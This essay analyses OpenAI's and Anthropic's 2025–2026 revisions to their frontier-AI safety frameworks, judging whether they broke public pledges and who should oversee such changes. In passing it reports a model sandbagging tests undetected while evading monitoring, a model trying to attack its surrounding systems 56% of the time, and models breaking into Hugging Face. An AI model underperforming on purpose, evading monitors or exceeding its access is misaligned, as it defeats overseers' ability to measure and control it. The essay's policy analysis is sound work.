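The other changes rest on the claim that the old measure was poor. OpenAI called repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach". A good argument for this view is that checking customers' identities can make a release safer without changing what the model can do in a test. But OpenAI replaced a fixed limit with a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, which is harder for outsiders to challenge. Its compliance was disputed before Astra. In February 2026 a watchdog accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model, and OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI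 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It introduced stricter security controls, paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On August 18 OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

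OpenAI's handling of Astra did not quite match the 2025 text, which required it to halt further development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. The company let some work continue while it was still defining its new requirements. OpenAI could reply that in August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that the framework required extra safeguards, not a halt, for a model merely forecast to reach that level. This reading is plausible, but it gives a developer a reason to delay confirming what its tests suggest.

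OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. The update was still unfinished when Astra came out, so OpenAI missed the chance to write detailed rules before it had a Critical model to release.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the planned rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Reaching a threshold is no reason to loosen the rule attached to it. The 2023 framework included an example in which OpenAI forecasts Critical cyber risk within six months and stops training until safeguards are in place. To its credit, OpenAI responded to Astra's capabilities by adding protections and did not claim that those capabilities released it from its pledge.

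### Whether the 2023 rule would have barred Astra

The 2023 rule forbade the release of a model that still scored above Medium with its safeguards in place. Critical capabilities alone did not rule out release. OpenAI stopped using that scoring method in 2025, so whether the rule would have forbidden Astra's release depends on how Astra would probably have scored.

Astra might not even have counted as Critical under the 2023 definition. Irregular, a security company that tested it, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, so it could not exploit all software. But under both versions of the framework, a model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal, and the evidence on that ability is mixed. In OpenAI's trial, Astra broke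 into a widely used browser without expert guidance. It took 29 hours to attack a version that lacked some security protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

Whether Astra had been rated High or Critical, it would have needed a new score of Medium or lower to be released. A Medium model makes skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need for key tasks. A High model can, among other things, develop valuable attacks on hardened targets by itself.

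At launch, most users had a version limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If the blocks held, that version could have scored Medium. But the 2023 tests had to cover the worst known case, including known tricks for evading safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, and OpenAI had further filters to catch the rest. If some still got through and produced a working attack on a hardened target, a strict tester would have scored the model High and barred the release.

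OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers, and later approved defenders, access to more advanced capabilities. Their version would probably have scored High or Critical if the capability tests were repeated, because limiting access to trustworthy users does not make a model less capable. The 2023 framework listed restricting a model to trusted parties as a potentially effective safeguard, but under its scoring method that safeguard would not lower the score.

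The 2023 framework also required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI had encouraging results from tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Astra never tried to attack them, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

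It is therefore unclear whether the 2023 rule would have barred the version most people received, though it would have required a test result that OpenAI no longer produces. The rule is more likely to have barred the testers' version, but the framework's allowance for trusted parties might have permitted it. The 2025 revision mainly let OpenAI's leaders decide a question that would previously have been decided by a test score.

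### Why persuasion is a different case

OpenAI kept its cybersecurity threshold in 2025 but removed the one for persuasion. Under the 2023 framework, a model was rated High if its content was as persuasive as that of someone able to change opinion across a country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI warned that a High model could dramatically affect elections, and it could not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the score to Medium.

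In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to its ordinary rules, under which it investigates misuse and limits the use of its products for political campaigns. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and that persuasion did not meet the framework's new criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

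None of the four claims quite fits this change. OpenAI decided that the risk belonged elsewhere. It did not report that models were less persuasive than it had feared, that its tests had failed or that safeguards were unattainable. Its definition of serious harm does not explain the decision either, because both versions defined such harm roughly as many deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not specify which of the new criteria persuasion failed. It might have argued that societies can correct false beliefs over time, but an election result is hard to reverse.

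Anthropic noted in its 2024 policy that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it, which is a reasonable case for leaving it out. But withdrawing a promise is different from never having made one, and poor understanding of a capability is a reason to improve the tests before dropping the threshold.

The removal also reduces the effect of new evidence. The 2023 framework proposed testing whether a model could change political beliefs or raise charitable donations more effectively than material written by people. That framework could have required OpenAI to hold back a model that clearly beat skilled campaigners. The 2025 framework would not, although OpenAI could still restrict how customers use the model. By contrast, Astra's cybersecurity results led to pauses and new safeguards because a threshold was still in place.

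### Who has to prove what

A developer's tests often neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, so someone has to decide what happens by default. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it without surprising advances. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability.

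The same reasoning applies to changing a pledge. Suppose that dropping a safeguard that turns out to be necessary costs 99 times as much as keeping one that turns out to be unnecessary. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the developer should drop the safeguard only when

99*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1%

Now suppose that the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. It has a test that wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time. How much a clean result lowers *p* depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model:

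| Independent clean results | Remaining chance of danger if the test catches 80% of dangerous models | Remaining chance if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 22% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 11% |

With the better test, the developer needs three clean results before it can drop the safeguard. It can add a safeguard without any test, because its initial suspicion of 30% is already far above the 1% cutoff. Loosening a pledge may therefore need stronger evidence than tightening it, even though the same cutoff applies to both.

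Tests may understate a model's capabilities, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI's 2025 framework also treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model.

This approach requires a low probability of danger, not proof that there is none. Requiring proof would make every pledge permanent, because nobody could provide it. How low the probability must be depends on the stakes. If dropping a necessary safeguard does only four times as much harm as keeping an unnecessary one, the cutoff rises to 20%, and one clean result from the better test is enough.

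The developer should also publish the evidence against its proposal. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff who proposed a change had to summarize the evidence for and against it. Under the 2025 version, the company's advisory group reviews changes, but the framework no longer includes that requirement.

### When a strict pledge protects the wrong thing

An overly strict pledge can make people less safe by using up staff time that would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of testing after every three months of improvements to a model. The company found that this schedule led its teams to focus on testing often rather than thoroughly, and changed the interval to six months. It also stopped committing to specific tests in advance, partly because they might miss new risks.

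A pledge can also burden the people it is supposed to protect. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If a safeguard blocks many defenders and few attackers, keeping it may increase the danger.

These are good reasons to move effort from one safeguard to another, but weaker reasons to reduce the total. When Anthropic reviewed its policy's first year, it found several small lapses, including a set of tests completed three days late, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It used the extra days to improve the tests, which supports its view. But such a short delay also suggests that the schedule was nearly achievable, and the company could have allowed a short grace period instead of doubling the interval between tests.

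A developer that makes this argument should name the better work it will do with the time it saves, and later report whether it did that work. If it drops a weekly test and adds nothing in its place, it probably abandoned the pledge because keeping it was inconvenient.

### The timing of a change

As with the arbitration clauses, an early change usually deserves more trust than one made just before a release, because the developer has less reason to favor a particular product and outsiders have time to object. OpenAI published its new rules for Critical models in April 2025, nearly 16 months before it first suspected that Astra might be one, so it is unlikely to have written them to get Astra released.

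But an early date is not conclusive, because a developer can forecast its own progress much better than the public can. A change that looks early to outsiders may come when a difficult model is already in training. Early changes also rest on thinner evidence. Someone who rewrites a cybersecurity threshold after months of testing a powerful model knows far more than someone who wrote it three years earlier.

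A developer that discovers a new danger should tighten its rules immediately, but one that wants to loosen its rules after a model has crossed a threshold should normally apply the change only to later models. OpenAI tightened its rules the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. Sixteen days before it released Astra, it announced that it would rewrite its framework, but it assessed Astra under the existing version. If it had published a looser version the day before the release, even good reasons for the change would have been hard to believe.

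If a developer has strong evidence that an old rule is wrong and cannot wait until the next model to change it, it can publish the current model's results under both the old rule and the new one. Readers can then see whether the change affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI did something similar with two biology tests it was retiring, reporting Astra's results on them alongside those from the new tests.

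## Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which centered on a pause commitment. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with plans, recommendations and much narrower promises. Anthropic (2026) gave nearly every reason a developer can give for such a change, including competition from rivals, unclear evidence and the need for safeguards it could not build alone.

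### The pledge and its exits before 2026

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

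The same version had an emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defense. An ordinary commercial rival would not have met this description. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish the details as far as possible.

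Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much broader clause. It applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

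Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research in two. A model could cross the lower one by doing the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one by dramatically speeding up AI progress. In May, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month, so it narrowed the standard just before applying it. It justified the change on safety grounds, saying that terrorists were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to obtain stolen weights.

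The pause commitment survived these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had reserved the right for its board to amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### What version 3.0 contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It uses the recommendations to guide its research and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

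The difference is clearest for AI that can greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even state-backed teams could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system itself is unlikely to cause one. Its own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behavior, and systematic tests of its models' values. They do not include stopping if it cannot make the strong argument, although stopping was the most important part of the old pledge.

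Some promises stayed fairly firm. Anthropic will keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards. It also took on two new duties:

- **Frontier Safety Roadmaps** set public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress, and describes the goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports**, due every three to six months, assess the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and explain whether their benefits justify it. If the company defends a decision partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

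The closest remaining provision to a pause commitment is in Appendix A, which contains three promises that depend on competitors. The appendix defines a "highly capable" model, roughly, as one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or loses its lead |
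| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

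Neither promise to delay covers a close race with a careless competitor, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Anthropic designed the appendix this way because it thinks a pause in such a race could do harm. But this is also when a company is most likely to be tempted to cut corners, and when the public would most want an assurance.

### The amendments since February

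Anthropic had amended the policy four times by early July. The most important changes were to the threshold for accelerated AI research, which also determines when a model counts as highly capable.

Version 3.0 set that threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, it makes a ninefold annual gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one year, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

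Version 3.1 compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, added a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company had ever observed without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. This would count as doubling under version 3.1, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the threefold rate (3 × 3 = 9). It would not count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

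Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that steady progress gives less reason to expect runaway improvement. This is a sensible definition of the danger, but raising the threshold also narrowed the promises in Appendix A.

The other amendments were smaller. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not require it to do so. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it approval over the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 also reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November.

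### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but called it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 of the policy still includes this concession.

Outsiders have more reason to trust a policy change made early. But the 2024 clause already covered reckless rivals, and using it would have required Anthropic to identify an actual one. The company avoided that requirement by changing the policy in advance.

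Anthropic's next reason was that the evidence of risk was ambiguous. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and other companies of the danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

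This explains why the pledge did not persuade others, but not why Anthropic could not keep it. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards and reported doing so at reasonable cost.

Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that meeting its highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This example overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic itself recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, for AI that accelerates research. But SL4 is still very demanding, and the company could reasonably doubt that it would meet that standard before its models reached the threshold.

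Anthropic's last reason was weak political will. It wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. This was a fair description of Washington in February 2026, but it was soon out of date. By the end of September, six companies had signed commitments with the White House, and the heads of the leading laboratories had endorsed slower development. An unfavorable political climate is a better reason to suspend a pledge than to delete it. Version 3.0 has no term that restores the old commitment if the climate improves, although the promise to match careful competitors partly serves that purpose.

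Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a LessWrong post. He had pushed for the change for about a year. His reasons overlapped with the company's, but he also thought that preparing for distant safety levels had given Anthropic the wrong incentives, which distorted its safety work. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that readers could easily have taken it as a promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

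### Whether the power to amend settles the matter

Anthropic used its power to amend the policy rather than claim an excuse, and there is a good case that it needed nothing more. Readers could see from the start that the policy might change. The company followed its own procedure, published its reasons, and made the change before it had defined the higher levels or announced that a model had reached them.

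But the earlier versions also specified when Anthropic might loosen its safeguards because of someone else's recklessness. Those clauses set conditions, such as consulting governments or admitting how dangerous AI systems had become. The conditions would have been pointless if the company could avoid them by amending the policy. The more natural reading is that the general power to amend the policy was for improving it, and that Anthropic could loosen safeguards in response to competition only under the specific clauses.

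The timing of the change is also awkward. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Anthropic first had its much stronger Mythos-class models that same month. Outsiders did not know this when they read the new policy.

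None of this proves that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid a pause. Amodei also said that the company kept Mythos from general release until June, when stronger cybersecurity protections were ready, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. A company that only wanted to move faster would not have done that. Still, the power to amend a policy is not enough to justify removing its central promise when only the company that made the promise knows how close it is to taking effect.

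### The five contract questions

If Anthropic had claimed that changed circumstances excused it from its pause commitment, the answers to the questions drawn from contract law would have been as follows. Such a claim is strong only if the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are "yes" and the answers to the others are "no".

| Question | Best answer for Anthropic | Best answer against | Verdict |
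|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event come after the promise? | Federal politics turned away from safety after 2023, and experience showed how ambiguous the tests are | The race it feared had not arisen | Partly |
| Was its absence a basic assumption of the promise? | The pledge was a bridge to joint action by companies and governments | Anthropic only hoped for joint action | No |
| Did Anthropic cause it? | It supported state regulation and did not choose the political climate | It helps set the pace of the race, and decides when to build the models that trigger a pause | Partly |
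| Does the event defeat performance or its purpose? | A lone pause could put careless developers in front | Anthropic can still pause, and has identified no such developer | Not yet |
| Did Anthropic take on the risk? | It always warned that the policy would change | It foresaw the difficulty and wrote clauses about reckless rivals | Yes |

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had recognized when it wrote the policy that some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The builders in *Davis* had also worried about a labor shortage before they signed, and the House of Lords still held them to the contract.

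Anthropic's strongest argument is that pausing alone would defeat the pledge's purpose if it made the world more dangerous. But a danger that may arrive later cannot excuse breaking a promise today. For example, a tenant still owes this month's rent even if she expects the building to burn down next year.

The excuse therefore fails, though the facts would support an adjustment of the kind French and German law allow. Anthropic would replace the safeguards it could not build with demanding ones that it could, and would keep its promise to stop if it lacked even those. Anthropic rejected defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, because this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This is a good objection to trivial requirements, but a weaker one to requirements that are hard yet achievable, which is how the company describes its new plans.

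### Revocation and the dispute over reliance

Under the International Law Commission's test, whether a public declaration can be withdrawn depends on its terms, on reliance, and on whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The terms of Anthropic's pledge support its withdrawal on procedure, because the company had reserved the power to revise the pledge and did so openly. They support it less on substance, because the company did not meet the conditions it had set for loosening safeguards. The changes Anthropic cited would also be hard to fit within the strict limits of article 62, for the same reasons they fail in contract law.

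Reliance is therefore the most contested factor. Habryka described conversations in which Anthropic employees led him to think the commitments were firm. Karnofsky asked for specifics, which was fair because people easily misremember private conversations and an employee's enthusiasm for a policy cannot bind the company.

Some of the evidence is public, however. *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, an October 2023 essay by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, argued that people who wanted a pause should support policies like Anthropic's because they specify when a developer must stop and what would allow it to resume. Hubinger was writing for himself, but his argument makes sense only if the promise to stop is real. Someone who campaigned less for a legally required pause after reading the essay would have relied on the pledge.

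Anthropic's own statements also point to reliance. The company credits the policy with encouraging rivals to adopt similar frameworks and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down which practice it was. He did not mention the pause commitment, but Anthropic should expect that some recruits joined because of it, since it was the company's most famous safety practice.

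A commitment can influence people without harming them when it is abandoned. OpenAI lost nothing by writing its own framework, and California's law remains in force whatever Anthropic does. People who gave something up because of the commitment have the best complaint, such as an employee who declined a better offer or an advocate who dropped a demand for regulation. Nobody has counted them, and asking for specifics, as Karnofsky did, remains the right way to find out how many there are.

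Criticism of the change continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin objected that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied on October 21 that both decisions were necessary for flexibility and that the company's costly safety decisions far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

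Amodei's record of costly decisions is relevant to whether people should trust Anthropic, but it does not refute Calvin's point about the pledge, because someone who has kept other promises can still have broken this one. Flexibility is also an odd defense for removing a pause commitment, since such a commitment is meant to limit a company's flexibility when stopping becomes expensive.

Habryka and Mowshowitz were more careful than either side of that exchange, since they held that changing a policy can be right and still break a promise. Anthropic's announcement instead described the change as restructuring a living document. Karnofsky came closer to admitting a broken promise when he accepted that the company was responsible for how people had understood the policy.

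Anthropic narrowly fails this test. It acted openly and gave reasons, so it did not withdraw the pledge on a whim. But circumstances had not changed fundamentally, at least some people had probably relied on the pledge, and the new policy took effect the day Anthropic announced it, which left them no time to adjust. Anthropic's case would have been much stronger if it had given six months' notice and kept the old commitment in force during that time.

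### Efficient breach

The strict form of efficient breach theory does not justify Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment, for the same reasons that it cannot justify breaking public safety pledges in general.

Anthropic has a better argument based on overall benefit. In February 2026, before any pause was due, it announced that it would not keep its commitment, which lawyers call anticipatory repudiation. The immediate harm was the loss of assurance that Anthropic would pause, and the value of that assurance depends on whether it really would have done so.

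Suppose a pause would have prevented harm worth 100, and outsiders thought there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would keep its word. They would have valued the pledge at 90. If the true chance was only 20%, they lost protection worth 20, but they also stopped overvaluing the pledge by 70, a mistake that might have kept them from demanding a law. In that case the change helped them. If the true chance was 80%, they lost protection worth 80, nearly everything they thought they had. Only people inside the company could have estimated the true chance well, and they have an interest in the answer.

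Anthropic replaced the pledge with a roadmap of goals. One was to build an automated system for finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. By April it had also launched the security research projects it had promised.

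These are real improvements, and they support Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get more done than distant ones. But they replace only part of the protection the pause offered. Better testing of filters makes misuse harder but does little if the danger comes from a stolen model or from AI research that moves too fast for anyone to oversee. Anthropic could also have kept the pause commitment and still published a roadmap and Risk Reports.

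Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment was not an efficient breach, and the wider claim that it was a net benefit is unproven. That claim is strongest if the old pledge was already empty, which is awkward for the company to argue.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic faced the kind of situation it had written the pledge for. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator discussed the threshold for accelerated AI research. In a November 2 filing, it warned that it might imminently meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026) noted that the same filing raised the possibility of rewriting the policy.

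On November 10 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

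Version 2.2, the policy in force until February, had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for any model that crossed it. The definitions differ, so a model might meet one and not the other. Even so, under that policy Anthropic would at least have had to stop unless it could show that its coming models fell short of the old threshold or that the stricter safeguards were ready.

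It is less clear whether the promises in Appendix A now apply. They depend on a "highly capable" model, which version 3.4 defines as one that crosses the threshold. Since version 3.1, however, a company-wide rate of progress can also meet the threshold, so it can be met without any particular model crossing it. On a narrow reading, Anthropic has no highly capable model yet, because it has not designated one. On a broader reading, it expects to build one soon, and the promise for when Anthropic is in the lead covers a model that it "will imminently develop". The broader reading fits the policy's purpose better, because a promise to delay is of little use if it begins only after the model exists.

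Even then, that promise would require clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and such evidence probably does not exist. OpenAI is close behind or level on many measures, and Constantin reported that Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That skill is different from AI research, but near parity in it does not suggest that Anthropic has a large lead.

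The promise to match careful competitors also seems unlikely to apply, because it requires strong evidence that every competitor about to have a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer, few people would say that the whole industry can show this. The promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguard may apply, but it never depended on the threshold and does not require a delay.

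The November statement therefore probably did not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic is in a close race, which Appendix A does not cover. A critic could fairly say that the company wrote commitments for situations unlikely to occur. Anthropic could reply that it wrote them to encourage its rivals to demonstrate their own safety, and that the commitments would take effect if the rivals did so.

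Anthropic does not appear to have said which reading it accepts. According to Zinner, the company wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page that the threshold had been met.

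Amodei's essay at the end of November gives the best indication of the company's current view. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This reverses the burden of proof in the old policy, which required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards in order to continue. Under Amodei's formula, the company continues unless it becomes convinced that safety cannot be achieved, and it judges that for itself.

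Yet in the same essay he announced the training delay and a 14-day waiting period before new models could be used in research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had taken the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it did so a month later. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismissed the waiting period as hopelessly short. Häggström assumed that reaching the most dangerous capabilities would take six more generations of models, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

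Amodei described these steps as voluntary, so they did not fulfill any commitment in Appendix A. But they weaken one of the arguments for removing the pause commitment, because a company that can delay a major training run while its rivals carry on could also promise in advance to do so, under stated conditions and for a limited time.

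## Who should judge whether a developer is released

A developer that asks to be released from a pledge usually holds most of the evidence about its claim and also decides the claim. When Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, only people inside the company knew how capable its unreleased models were. For centuries, judges have distrusted letting a party decide its own case. In 1610 Edward Coke ruled against London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed a doctor named Thomas Bonham for practicing without its license. One of his reasons was that the College kept half of the fines, so it gained from finding people guilty.

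A better judge would see the evidence, gain nothing from the answer, decide while the answer still mattered and have the power to refuse. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions:

| Possible judge | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Complete | None | Days | Full, but over their own request |
| Company board or trust | Good, mostly through what executives show it | Partial | Weeks | Varies by company |
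| Outside evaluator | Good if the company allows it | Depends on its funding and ties | One to four months | None |
| Public scorer | Published material only | Usually high | Months | None |
| Regulator or attorney general | Can demand documents | High, but subject to politics | Months or years | Limited in the United States, broader in the EU |
| Court | Can order disclosure | High | Years | Strong, if someone has the right to sue |

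### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is in charge of carrying out. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not warn the public beforehand.

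The Trust has more power over some individual decisions. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report containing this argument. For other Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the Trust.

The Trust can reject an argument about marginal risk, one of the most sensitive in the policy, but has only a right to be consulted on amendments. This makes it easier to change the policy than to use the argument. Executives who expected the Trust to reject it could ask the board to amend the policy instead. Giving the Trust a veto over any amendment that weakens a safeguard would close that gap.

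One person at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, helps write the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it. Employees provide some check on this. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. In February 2026 the company added a way for them to ask informally whether something might be a violation. About once a year an outside firm also reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

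In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcomed the new Risk Reports but pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested the company could easily promise to get the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. To use that power, directors have to learn of a decision in time and be willing to overrule the people who run the company.

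OpenAI has looser rules for changing the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations. Several executives can propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. The procedure does not require the committee to approve a change before it takes effect.

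### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, at first with limited access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its findings on the risks from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's report also depended heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring.

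Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though the company did neither.

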